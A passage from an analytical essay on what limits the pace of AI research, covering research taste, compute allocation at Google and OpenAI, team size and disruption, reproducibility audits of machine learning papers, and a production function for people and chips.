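Sourbut thinks that research taste is largely specific to a field. General habits such as open-mindedness and careful planning carry over, and some people learn faster than others. But nobody is born with a feel for which experiments will reveal most about a new material or a new kind of language model. Experts who move to another field almost always need time there before they can contribute. They also learn more by doing research than by reading or talking about it, because a description leaves out much of what the experimenter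 saw.

On this view, taste is a kind of capital that researchers build up through experience and that loses value as they forget, get distracted or fall behind. Intuitions can go out of date very quickly in AI, though they stay useful for a long time in slow-moving fields.

A calculation shows how much the speed of the field could matter. If a researcher learns from 100 experiments a year, and a third of everything they have learned goes out of date each year, their useful experience will level off at about 300 experiments' worth, where yearly losses equal yearly gains. If the field speeds up and half goes out of date each year, the level falls to 200. Although the researcher is just as clever and hard-working, they would now have to learn from 150 experiments a year to stay at 300.

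This complicates the comparison between people and compute, because researchers' taste partly depends on how much compute they have had. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, which also gives its researchers better judgment for later work. Giving excellent researchers few experiments would waste their skill and eventually erode it. Someone who leaves a frontier lab for a place with little compute will probably become a worse judge of frontier work within a few years, although they may become a better judge of small-scale work.

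More chips improve research taste only up to a point, because a person can study only so many results closely. Sourbut also offers an argument without measurements. The account would better support the view that skilled people set the pace if somebody showed that researchers with the same access to experiments still differ greatly in what they learn from them.

### What hiring and pay show

If skilled people are the limit, an employer with plenty of money should still struggle to find them. METR appears to be in that position. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in 2026 that the problem was talent, not money. METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million, enough to pay 140 people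 the top salary for a year if it had no other costs.

Barnes was talking about one field, the independent evaluation of AI for safety. A Chinese account of the same interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that Barnes would ideally have made the team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said that the shortage limited the questions the team could study, especially about AI systems' internal reasoning, and would have been very happy to see the field grow tenfold.

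But some of the people METR needs may already work elsewhere. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, but it offers no stock, which can make up a large part of a lab employee's pay. Its president, Chris Painter, thought that more lab employees might join if there were clear regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. It could not grow that quickly if the shortage were purely one of skill. METR also probably notices a shortage of chips less than other research groups do. It refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees but, as 金融界 reports, accepts compute from the companies.

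High pay at the labs is harder to interpret. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite it as evidence that the best researchers are much better than the rest. Meta's very large offers in 2025 seem to fit this view, since companies probably wouldn't pay so much if they thought skill made little difference.

The value of a skilled researcher depends partly on how much compute they direct. Suppose somebody decides how to use $100 million of compute a year, and their better choices make it 10% more productive. Their judgement is worth about $10 million a year to the company. If the same person directed $1 million of compute a year, their judgement would be worth about $100,000. A company that buys a hundred times as many chips may therefore be willing to pay a hundred times as much for the same skill, even if skilled people are no harder to find than before.

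High pay is evidence that skill matters, but not that skilled people are scarcer than chips. Chip prices also rose in 2026, and both can be scarce at once. A company may also pay for advantages that don't help the field as a whole, such as keeping a researcher away from a competitor or learning what the competitor knows. Executives can also overestimate a famous researcher.

To find out what is holding an employer back, it is more useful to know what it can't get at the going price than to know the price. A company that can get as many chips and researchers as it wants should keep spending on each until another dollar brings the same benefit either way. At that point neither is holding it back more than the other, however much they cost. A company can't balance its spending like this when one of them is unavailable. METR had the money for more researchers but couldn't find them. At least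 one startup couldn't find a suitable contract for chips, though it had the money.

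## The view that organisation sets the pace

Google has had an easier time than most companies getting both chips and skilled people. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and its researchers introduced the transformer. In 2026, however, some of its best-known researchers left, and others complained that they couldn't get enough compute. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June launch target by months.

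The organisational view is that chips and talent achieve little until a company concentrates them on a few well-chosen projects. Organisation also determines whose judgement about research guides how the chips are used. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on DeepMind's Go program, described AI to Bloomberg as a contest over who has the most compute and who can use it better. The story, which also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), relies mostly on named former Google researchers.

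### Who gets the chips

Before 2023, Google had two AI labs that allocated compute differently. At Google Brain, researchers followed their own interests with little supervision. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices changed with demand. Some colleagues pooled their credits and used one another's while the owners slept or were on holiday, according to Anna Goldie, a former Google researcher. DeepMind had a more top-down structure.

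Suppose 100 researchers share 1,000 chips, ten each. Someone whose idea needs 500 chips for a month must persuade 49 colleagues to give up all of theirs, so the test will probably never happen. A manager who controls all 1,000 chips can approve it in an afternoon. But if the manager is wrong, the lab loses half its compute for the month, whereas a researcher who is wrong about a small idea wastes only ten chips. So the more chips it takes to test a good idea, the stronger the case for central control over a market. Former Google employees told Bloomberg that worthwhile projects needed much less compute when models were smaller, which may be why Brain's system worked for as long as it did.

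OpenAI allocates compute centrally. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, described the process in a podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one or two months, Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. About 500 people work in research, and Chen wants them to learn the company's priorities from how it allocates compute as well as from what managers say. Staff try to make backroom deals for GPUs, and Chen said refusals were the hardest decisions.

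A lab can rank projects centrally without putting all its compute into one model. Chen said that exploration gets more compute than training the models OpenAI releases, which fits the company's 2024 spending. But the system depends on two people judging 300 projects. Ten minutes on each would take them 50 hours, so they must rely heavily on what team leaders tell them.

### One large run or many small projects

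Until 2023 Google had two labs, Brain and DeepMind, each building its own language models. Jeff Dean, who had led the work at Brain, argued in a half-page memo that it was silly to split the company's compute and best ideas. In April that year Google merged the labs as Google DeepMind. According to Alba and Love (2023), the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected the combined team to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Dean described the memo in a 2026 interview that a Google employee held with four leaders of Gemini, the company's main family of models (The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, edited transcript).

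Another of the four, Noam Shazeer, said that one unified team was much better than five small, fragmented ones. Five teams that each have a fifth of the compute can train only smaller models, and each has to prepare its own data and build its own training software. But separate teams do try different designs. Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer at the time, said that Dean had always wanted to build something more flexible than the current Gemini design, but experiments had favoured the current one. A lab with a single large project learns about the alternatives only if it sets aside enough compute to test them properly.

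Google seems to have found this difficult. Andrew Dai, a former researcher at its AI lab, told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company is training a large model. Researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that researchers at the top labs who join the big run get compute and promotion, while those who don't may get no chips.

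Dai's own case shows that this pressure can lead researchers to leave. In 2025 he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. It couldn't tell, and neither could rival models. He wanted to build AI that understood images better, concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, and left to found a startup, Elorian.

Antonoglou had a similar disagreement with Google over reinforcement learning. While working on Gemini, he felt that the company gave too little compute to post-training, the stage that adapts a model after pretraining. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, thought reinforcement learning was the next frontier, and in 2024 they left to found ReflectionAI. According to Chen, OpenAI had decided by late 2023 to bet on teaching language models to reason, although this was very unpopular at the time. The bet later succeeded with o3, largely because of reinforcement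 learning. If both accounts are right, some researchers at Google had a similar idea at about the same time, but the two companies differed in how much compute they gave it.

### The cost of coordination

People in larger teams spend more time keeping one another informed. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of five has ten pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225. A manager could divide the 50 into ten teams of five and have only the team leaders talk across teams. That leaves 145 pairs, ten inside each team and 45 among the leaders. But anything one team learns then reaches another through two leaders, who may leave out important details.

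The merger made this problem worse for Google at first, because it joined large teams in London and California, which are eight hours apart. Dean said that this never makes collaboration easy, though he thought the company had handled it well.

Large organisations can also be slow to decide. Goldie complained that she had to ask about "10 layers" of people above her for permission. When she planned to leave, Google offered her more compute to stay, but she left and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence. The startup has raised $335 million, and she says it has about as much compute as Google had offered her. She gained the power to decide how to use it. Her case is unusually good evidence that researchers care about organisation as well as compute, but it doesn't show that her research now goes faster. Like Dai and Antonoglou, she also runs a company that competes with Google for staff and investors,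 so she has a reason to stress Google's faults.

### Research, infrastructure and product

A lab also has to decide how its researchers should work with the engineers who make large training runs possible. Chen thinks a company that ranks research scientists above engineers has "already lost the game", because a big model depends on many small gains in speed and on getting the numerical details right. If engineers had less status, good people would probably avoid the work, and researchers would have to wait to test their ideas.

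Product teams can help researchers, but they also use chips. Dean argued that having many users helps a lab see where its model falls short, which is hard to learn from benchmarks alone. But Google's search and cloud businesses compete with DeepMind for TPUs, and Google Cloud had a backlog of more than $460 billion in contracted work in spring 2026. Pichai has said that the company makes sure DeepMind has the compute it needs to build cutting-edge models, but this doesn't necessarily help a DeepMind researcher whose project is unrelated to Gemini.

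In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini, and reports to Pichai without the title of chief executive (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Hassabis wrote that the change would let him focus on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs (ETV Bharat, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). But a chairman without daily control may find it harder to get chips for long-term work. Google had recently disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that earned Hassabis a Nobel Prize (Engadget, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, 2026).

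### Shazeer, Brin and Hassabis

Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google in 2021 to start the chatbot company Character.AI. He left after Google proved slow to release products that used generative AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. He returned in August 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion and became a co-leader of Gemini. Quartz (2026) reported that Google also got non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology, and part of Shazeer's team came with him.

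Less than two years later, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, Shazeer told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. The report also said that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation process to move compute to projects he thinks important, and that Hassabis had expressed frustration about how little compute went to long-term research.

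These claims are not equally well supported:

| Event | Basis |
|---|---|
| Merger of Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | Pichai's blog post |
| Payment of $2.7 billion, 2024 | Press reports, which vary between "more than $2 billion" and $2.7 billion |
| Pause of some research projects, 2024 | Dai, a named former researcher |
| Shazeer's note about the cut in compute | The Wall Street Journal, which gave no source |
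| Shazeer's move to OpenAI, June 2026 | Shazeer's own post |
| Brin's changes to compute allocation | Unnamed "people familiar with the matter" |
| Hassabis's frustration over long-term research | Unnamed "people familiar with the matter" |

In his public farewell, Shazeer said that leaving was a difficult decision and that he was proud of the team. The timing suggests that the cut mattered to him, but he may have had other reasons for leaving.

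The cut may also have been right. If the other project was more promising, a good manager would have moved the chips, however famous the person who lost them. Outsiders don't know how large the cut was or what the other project achieved, though it does seem wasteful to pay billions for a researcher's judgement and then withhold the means to test it. Brin's interventions are just as hard to judge. A founder can rescue a good idea that a committee has missed, but teams can't plan long experiments if allocations can change without warning. Dai said one advantage of a startup is that nobody takes away compute it has paid for.

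### Publication and secrecy

Google published the transformer in 2017, and other companies built on it, as the "T" in ChatGPT reflects (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). Publishing lets outsiders test and improve an idea, but it also helps competitors. When labs keep their results secret, each may use compute to repeat experiments that others have already run.

Labs now guard details even when the basic method is public. In the 2026 interview, Oriol Vinyals, another Gemini leader, began to explain how Google distils a large model into a smaller one, and Dean jokingly told him not to. Vinyals then said the team mostly used the method from the original paper, with modest changes. In that case, the public literature contained most of what a competitor needed.

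Secrecy can also spread inside a company. Before joining OpenAI, Chen worked in high-frequency trading, where people were valued for what they knew, so they hid discoveries even from colleagues and trust was low. A lab that rewards researchers mainly for personal discoveries could have the same problem. And no company can stop people from learning. Shazeer now leads OpenAI's research on model architecture, and what he learned from Gemini will inevitably influence his judgement.

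### Small teams and large teams

Research on science in general offers some evidence about team size. Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, 2019). They concluded that small teams tend to open new directions, while large teams tend to develop existing ones.

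Their measure, the disruption index, depends on how later work cites a paper:

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, *D* is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A score near 1 means the paper has displaced the work it built on, and a score near −1 means later researchers nearly always cite the two together.

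The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption, ranked in percentiles, fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers controlled for subject and compared the same scientists on teams of different sizes.

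Critics think the index largely reflects the length of reference lists. The more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to cite at least one of them, which tends to lower *D*. Larger teams cite more references. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, analysed 7.8 million articles with controls for this and found that the effect of team size was close to noise and became positive at eight or more authors. They point out that most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in *D* can greatly change a paper's percentile ranking.

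In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as solo authors'. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. Average disruption on this measure rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and prize-winning papers stood out much more clearly than on the old measure.

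Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend the original finding in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They use the example of a Nobel-winning 1995 paper on producing a Bose–Einstein condensate, an ultracold state of matter, from sodium atoms. The work built on an earlier success with rubidium, and the paper scores −0.55 on the old index but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 had positive scores on the new one.

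Their explanation is that a little-cited reference can rarely produce a negative score. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if all 100 papers that cite the reference also cite the paper, the score for that reference is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8. Much-cited papers therefore tend to look disruptive on the new measure. Prize-winning papers have many citations, and larger teams' papers have somewhat more than small teams' papers, so this tendency may explain part of what Huang and Xie found.

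Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references among 9.4 million articles, and found that teams were still more likely than solo authors to write papers in the 5% with the lowest *D*. This is good evidence that large teams do more work that develops existing ideas. It doesn't show that small teams do more of the most disruptive work, the part of the original finding that matters most to a lab looking for new ideas.

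The finding may not apply to machine learning. Wu and colleagues found that engineering and computing were consistent exceptions, probably because researchers in those fields often publish at conferences and the data covered only journals. The number of authors on a paper is also a poor indicator of the size of the lab that employs them.

A frontier lab probably needs both small and large teams. Some ideas need few chips to test, as the transformer did, but training a large model takes specialists in data, infrastructure and numerical methods working on the same system. Dean described Gemini's researchers running many small experiments, presenting the results, and combining the ideas that looked promising. OpenAI's 300 projects among 500 people average fewer than two people each, though some must be far larger and many people probably work on several.

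Dividing people into small teams is not enough if every team has to justify its chips by the next release. Wu and colleagues found that small teams funded by major government agencies were as likely as large teams to develop existing ideas. They suggest this may be because reviewers are cautious or applicants try to please them. Google researchers who choose questions that might improve the next Gemini may be making a similar compromise.

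### Credit after success, blame after failure

Outsiders usually judge a lab's organisation after seeing its models. They praise its focus if the models are good, but may call the same focus rigidity if the models are late. In February, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* Hassabis's view that nobody could still call Google a sleeping giant. In August, SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, partly because of poor compute allocation. Both judgements were mostly about the lab Hassabis had run since 2023, so its basic structure can't explain both. By December, Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models.

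Insiders' accounts have the same weakness. Gemini's four leaders praised the merged team warmly in their interview, but three of them had left Google by August. Chen described a bet on reasoning that succeeded, but didn't say how many other unpopular bets OpenAI had lost. To know whether OpenAI's managers choose well, an outsider would need to see its old project rankings and what happened to the projects near the bottom.

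Decisions people made before the result was known are better evidence. Antonoglou left Google in 2024, when he couldn't be sure that reinforcement learning would matter so much. Comparing one lab before and after a change in how it allocates chips would be better still, but the 2023 merger is a poor test. ChatGPT had just pushed Google into spending heavily on language models, so Google would probably have progressed faster even without the merger.

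The chip shortage also complicates the comparison. Vinyals recalled that in Brain's early days, when his team ran out of computing power, Dean would change a number on an internal website and double its capacity. A company with that much spare capacity loses little by allocating it badly, because it can supply the neglected project as well. Google could no longer do this by 2026, when Pichai called it "compute constrained". But OpenAI's researchers presumably also wanted more GPUs than they could get when the company bet on reasoning, so a shortage alone doesn't explain why Antonoglou had to leave Google to pursue reinforcement learning.

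## The view that research practice sets the pace

A lab can give its chips to the right team and still waste them if the team's experiments produce wrong answers. Some researchers think much of the compute and labour in machine learning goes into results that don't hold up, and that more careful testing could therefore speed progress across the field as much as extra chips or staff.

A false result can waste far more research effort than went into the experiment that produced it. *Position* (2025), a paper urging machine learning conferences to open a track for refutations, points out that researchers lose time building on flawed work and that prizes for flawed papers encourage more of them. Failed runs, like the 42% that Kyutai discarded, are easy to spot, but an experiment that finishes and gives a misleading result looks like a success.

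### Weak baselines

Every training method has settings that researchers must choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each step. Finding good settings takes many training runs. A team tends to spend those runs on its own method, and may copy the baseline's settings from an older paper.

Suppose the copied baseline needs 100 GPU-hours to reach a target and the new method needs 50. The new method seems twice as fast. But if a better learning rate would let the baseline reach the target in 50 GPU-hours too, the new method is no faster.

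Papers proposing new optimizers, the rules that update a model's parameters during training, have often claimed to train models twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, showed that several of these papers had run AdamW with settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

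Wen and colleagues then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, and compared them on four sizes of model. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. On the largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Part of that decline may come from the settings, because the team tuned them only on models of up to about 500 million parameters and extrapolated to larger ones. A speedup of 1.1 times is still worth having on an expensive run, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon, one of the faster optimizers.

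Even careful testers can disagree. Another 2025 benchmark ranked the optimizers differently, and Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to its smaller batches. A batch is the text that a model processes between updates.

The complaint about baselines goes back to at least 2018, when Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* cited a study in which a series of supposed advances in network design came from better tuning. With equal tuning, the plain LSTM, hardly changed since 1997, performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that the field was growing faster than its supply of good reviewers and that careers rewarded quick, visible success, though they blamed no single cause. They argued from examples, including their own papers, and did not try to measure how common the problem was.

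### Chance differences

If a team trains the same model twice with different random starting values, the two models will get slightly different scores, so a small gain may be only noise.

Suppose the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a new method beats the baseline by 0.5 points with one run of each. Both scores are noisy, so the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. The gain is about 1.2 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they believe a result. With *n* runs of each method, the standard error falls to 0.3 × √(2/*n*).

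| Runs of each method | Standard error of the difference | A 0.5-point gain, in standard errors | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 53% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 2.9 | 82% |

The last column assumes that the team already knows how noisy its runs are and accepts a gain only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With three runs of each method, the team would miss a real 0.5-point gain almost half the time. Six runs of each would give it a good chance of finding the gain, but would take six times as much compute as one run of each.

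Trying many ideas makes the problem worse. If a team tests 20 useless changes once each, the luckiest will score on average about 0.56 points above its true level, which is more than the real gain in the example. That lucky result is also the one the team is most likely to publish.

### Tuning on the test data

Researchers should choose their settings using one set of data and keep another set aside to use once, at the end. If they look at the test score while still choosing, they will tend to pick whatever happened to do well on that particular test, much as the team above picked the luckiest of 20 runs.

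*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) reviewed papers on metric learning, which trains programs to recognise when two items are alike, for example in image search. It found that most had no separate data for tuning. Many reported the best accuracy from regular checks on the test data during training. Few gave confidence intervals, although many of the claimed improvements were only a few points.

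The comparisons were also often unfair. A widely cited 2017 paper used a newer network than its competitors. Before any training for the task, that network scored 48.7% on a standard set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for the older one. Metric learning papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave and colleagues reran various methods with the same network and tuned them without looking at the test data. Most then performed about equally well, and they concluded that the real improvement over the years was "marginal at best".

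### Methods that fail in other code or at other sizes

A method also sometimes works only in its inventors' software, because it depends on details that the paper leaves out. To test this, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase at Google (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). They ran each version five times for an eighth of the full training to measure how much the results varied between runs. They then trained each version in full and tested it on tasks such as summarising and translation.

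Most of the changes gave no meaningful gain. Those that helped were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues were using. In case it had implemented some methods incorrectly, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. All six who replied said it was correct. However, the team deliberately kept the training settings fixed, which may have been unfair to methods that need different ones.

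The test did pick out some lasting improvements. SwiGLU, a minor change that passed, was part of the standard baseline when Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They tested 19 other changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters, about five times the size of Narang and colleagues' models. The average score on 12 benchmarks varied by about 0.2 points across three baseline runs. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that, but only two still counted as improvements after a correction for the number of changes tested.

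The team then trained larger models, with 3 billion parameters. One of the two successful changes failed in all three attempts, but the other, Softpick, trained normally. Softpick had raised the average score by 0.9 points, from 48.3%, at the smaller size.

Zhao and colleagues also found that comparing loss, the usual shortcut, can hide a large drop in benchmark performance. With one change to attention, the loss was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's, but the benchmark score fell by 16 points. However, three runs give only a rough idea of the noise, and most of the changes had a single run with no tuning of their own.

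Such checks need little compute compared with training a model for release. Each run at the smaller size took about 16 hours on eight chips, so the whole stage took roughly 3,300 chip-hours.

### What audits found in 2026

AI agents can now install a paper's software and rerun its experiments, which makes it possible to check hundreds of papers. The results look very poor, but they reflect faults in the checking as well as in the papers.

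Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had four AI agents try to reproduce results from 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences. Even when the papers came with code, data and trained models, the best agent reproduced only 41% of the chosen results. Without code, the best rate was 15%. The agents often gave up too early, with failed attempts using only 29% of their compute budget on average. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. The papers were different, but the gap suggests that the agents were responsible for many of the failures.

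The research-review company SAI audited all 168 papers that ICML, another leading conference, chose for talks in 2026, the top 0.7% of submissions. Its agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. Press reports differ on how many papers those figures cover. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI finished full reproductions of 105. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts 92 with at least five claims that could be checked. 程 also stresses that failing to reproduce a result does not prove fraud. Some papers lacked files, and four relied on models that had since gone offline. Other faults were harder to excuse, such as a paper whose main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, when the figure in the released version was 6.31%.

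A much larger effort had more encouraging results. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event at which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and reproduced 266 in full. At least one claim was false or in dispute in 23% of the papers. But separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed refutations were wrong.

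Many reproduction failures come from a lack of time and money. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), 85 of the 133 results that the agent checked failed to run, but the agent judged that 68 of those needed no action from the authors. Volunteer reviewers can't do full reproductions at the prices in SAI's audit. According to 机器之心, the median cost was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each.

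The strongest evidence of real faults comes from an audit whose findings people checked. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system compare 100 papers with their code. It found 388 discrepancies of high or medium severity in the 87 papers that had released code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the system's findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect. The system could find the code behind every result it traced for just 8% of the papers. The audit shows that papers often misdescribe or leave out what their authors did, which makes the results hard to build on, but it doesn't show that most of the conclusions are false.

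Conferences have started to reward reproducibility work. In 2026, NeurIPS made a long-running reproducibility challenge an official track, which draws on papers that a journal has already reviewed (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*, 2026).

### Keeping a large training run going

Good practice also includes knowing how to run a large job without losing weeks of work. Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, along with a logbook of its training. *OPT* (2022) reports that the team trained the model on 992 GPUs over about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones, and the team swapped out over 100 machines.

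Routine competence can make a large difference to how much of a run is wasted. With about 105 restarts in two months, losing one hour each time would waste about 7% of the run, and losing five hours would waste more than a third. Teams limit the loss by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, and by spotting failures quickly.

Other problems come from the training itself, as when the loss suddenly shoots up and the model stops learning. The OPT team found it could recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. Early in training, it also tightened the cap on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3. Google's PaLM had the same trouble roughly twenty times, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), and its engineers went back to a checkpoint and skipped the data that came next. These remedies are mostly trial and error, so a team that has seen the problem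 before will fix it much sooner.

Some faults give no such warning. In 2025 Hugging Face had to restart the training of SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model, after the model had processed one trillion of a planned eleven trillion words and word fragments. The main run used 276,480 GPU-hours, more than 100 ablations used 115,200, and restarting and debugging used 46,080.

Small tests can't catch every fault of this kind. Most of Hugging Face's ablations used a model that fitted on a single chip, so they never tested tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each layer of a large model across several chips. The playbook warns of a subtle bug in that technique that can ruin training without anyone noticing.

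To find such faults, Hugging Face advises teams to "be paranoid" and start checking well before the main run. A team should first confirm that its evaluation software reproduces the published scores of well-known models, since every later decision depends on that software. It should then change one thing at a time and test even minor software updates. If the main run goes wrong, the team can look first at whatever it did not test.

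### Howard's case for small-scale research

If careful engineering can save so much compute, important research may not need much of it. Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, best known for its free course, argued this in 2018 after his team did very well in DAWNBench, a Stanford contest. One of its tasks was to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet as quickly or cheaply as possible.

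The first entry, in late 2017, took ten days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, fast.ai could do the same task in 18 minutes for about $35, or in 30 minutes for $14. Much of the gain came from better hardware, since the 18-minute run used 128 new GPUs and the first entry used eight old ones. The prices aren't quite comparable either, because fast.ai paid a discounted rate for spare cloud capacity.

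But training time on one machine with eight of the new GPUs also fell, from 15 hours to 3 in four months. The main techniques, such as starting with small versions of the images and doing the arithmetic at lower precision, were already known, but most researchers hadn't combined them. Howard concluded that important work did not require much compute, and noted that many of the field's basic discoveries had used very little.

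This has aged badly as an account of how to build the best models. The 18-minute run used about 38 GPU-hours, while pretraining and experiments for SmolLM3, a small model by today's standards, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. ImageNet was also largely a solved problem by 2018, so training on it faster couldn't show whether researchers could find the next important method with little compute.

Howard was more right about waste. Seven years later, researchers were still comparing new optimizers with a baseline that could have been twice as fast with one better setting. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun have also greatly reduced the training time for a small task.

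### Whether frontier labs make the same mistakes

Most of this evidence comes from published research, and frontier labs may do better. They can afford repeated runs, they have strong baselines, and they lose money when a result is wrong. An OpenAI researcher quoted by 机器之心 said that people at frontier labs hardly read conference papers any more because so many exaggerate or fake their results. The labs' choices partly support this. With a few exceptions such as Kimi K2's, the developers of large models had not adopted the optimizers that were said to halve training time, so the weak comparisons probably did them little harm. However, 机器之心 notes that the labs still use conference papers to decide whom to hire, so their new researchers may arrive with the same habits.

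Outsiders can't inspect the labs' internal tests, but three of the five insiders whom Forethought interviewed expected large gains from experiments without bugs.

Larger tests expose weak methods that small tests miss, as when one of Tencent's two promising changes broke down at 3 billion parameters. But large tests are expensive, and when small tests are sloppy, too many bad ideas reach the large ones.

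Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, five of which would each add 0.5 points and the rest nothing. Repeated runs vary by 0.3 points, as before. If the lab runs each idea once and promotes any that beats the baseline by 0.5 points, it will promote about 14, of which two or three work. If it runs each idea six times and promotes any with an average gain of 0.35 points, it will promote about six, of which four work.

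If a large test uses as much compute as 50 small runs and always gives the right answer, the first approach uses the equivalent of about 320 small runs per real improvement and the second about 225, so the careful lab gets more from its chips. But if a large test uses only as much compute as five small runs, the figures are about 70 and 155, and the lab would do better to test quickly and catch mistakes in the larger runs.

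A sensible lab would repeat only the runs that looked promising, which would use less compute than repeating them all. Better practice is therefore most valuable where large tests are most expensive, as at frontier labs, but it also uses compute.

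## How far skill can stand in for computing power

A lab that tests carefully can find as many real improvements as a less careful one while using fewer chips. Much of the disagreement about how far such savings can go can be expressed as a disagreement about one number in a standard economic equation, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

### An equation for people and chips

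Economists call the equation a constant-elasticity production function. For research, it reads:

*Y* = [*αK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

*Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, *K* is experimental compute, and *L* is the labour of researchers and engineers. For simplicity, each is measured as a multiple of its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, is how much compute matters at the start, and 1 − *α* is how much labour matters. The parameter *ρ*, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other.

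Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), instead of *ρ*. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises the cost of producing the same research will use about *σ*% more compute per employee. People and compute are complements if *σ* is below 1 (negative *ρ*) and substitutes if it is above 1 (positive *ρ*).

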